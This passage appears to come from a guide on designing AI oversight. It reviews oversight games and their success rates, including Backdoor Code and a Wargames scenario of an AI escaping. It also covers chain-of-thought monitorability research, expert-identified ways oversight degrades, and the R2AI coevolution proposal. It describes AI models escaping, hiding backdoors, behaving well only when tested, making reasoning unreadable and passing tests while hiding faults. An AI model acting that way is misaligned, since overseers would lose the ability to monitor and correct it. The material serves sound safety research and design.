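| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general capability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
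| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden opponent | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | The judge improves, the debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | The overseer improves, the escaping AI barely does | 9.4% |

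Debate's result is the highest but still poor, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Success falls further as the gap widens, though for Debate it levels off near 50%. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 70% chance each would both succeed only 49% of the time.

These percentages are not forecasts for real monitors. Engels and colleagues extrapolated the chains from single games, used models that are now old, and told the attackers to misbehave instead of training them to do so. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers did better mainly because more of their programs worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect. The differences between the games are more informative. A general advantage matters less in tasks where extra capability helps the overseer more than the target, so designers should try to give overseers such tasks.

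*Monitoring Monitorability*, a later paper from OpenAI, found that a weak monitor oversees a stronger agent better when the monitor has more computing time, and that the extra time helps more if the monitor can read the agent's chain of thought. Asking the agent follow-up questions also helped. Developers could instead replace the agent with a smaller model that reasons for longer, which can be as capable and easier to monitor but uses more computing power overall.

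### Preserving what overseers can see

These gains depend on the agent's reasoning staying readable and informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models can do more without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

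*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) summarises a report for which the UK AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts. The report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could deteriorate. For example, models' reasoning could become unreadable, models could behave well only when they recognise a test, and agents could store memories in formats people cannot read. Watching only an agent's actions provides a minimum level of oversight, but it works best when harmful actions are obvious. Methods that examine a model's internal state are promising but not yet mature enough to make up for the loss of other forms of oversight.

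The institute's general advice is to preserve current forms of oversight for longer while speeding up work on new ones. For a designer, this makes choosing which AI to oversee part of the design. An agent that keeps its reasoning and notes in plain text may be worth using even if a less readable one is slightly faster. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers publish monitorability tests with their models, which would let customers make that comparison.

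This approach reduces performance and costs money, and competitors may not accept those trade-offs. Designers may also rely too heavily on readable reasoning while it lasts. They can test for this by hiding the chain of thought from the overseer and measuring how many planted cases the overseer still catches. If the catch rate falls from 95% to 60%, the agent needs tighter permissions before its reasoning becomes unreadable.

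### Defences that keep adapting

Some researchers want to make continual adaptation the basis of AI safety. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R2AI*, call their version "safe-by-coevolution" and take the immune system as their model. It has three steps:

1. Verify that a system is within a defined safety margin when it enters use.
2. Improve it through simulated attacks, feedback and further training, and make sure that every upgrade stays within the margin.
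3. Repeat the second step, so that safety keeps pace with capability.

The proposed system combines fast models that respond in real time, slower models that verify and reason, a "safety wind tunnel" for simulated attacks, and contact with realistic environments. If the system crosses a red line or faces a danger that its safeguards do not cover, it halts its own progress, redefines its safety margin and uses trusted components to build a new, verifiable checkpoint.

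The argument has the form of a mathematical induction, so it is only as reliable as the check at each step. If each upgrade has a 1% chance of moving outside the safety margin undetected, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of 50 upgrades will do so. Coevolution in nature does not guarantee control either. Bacteria sometimes evolve resistance that their viruses cannot overcome, and immune systems protect populations even though many individuals still die. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that irreversible failures of that kind would be unacceptable in advanced AI.

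They also propose to keep improving one system instead of discarding unsafe versions as evolutionary methods do. This preserves useful work, but it feeds safety test results straight back into training. This could produce a system that passes the tests while hiding its faults, unless developers keep some tests and overseers outside the training loop.

GPT-Red's results support the claim that training against an improving attacker makes models more robust to the attacks that attacker can find, but they do not show that the process keeps a system within a safety margin. The procedure for halting and rebuilding, which doesn't require coevolution, is the easiest part to adopt now. It requires trusted components to rebuild from, a trigger for halting that is chosen in advance, and a method of detecting the trigger that the adapting system cannot influence.
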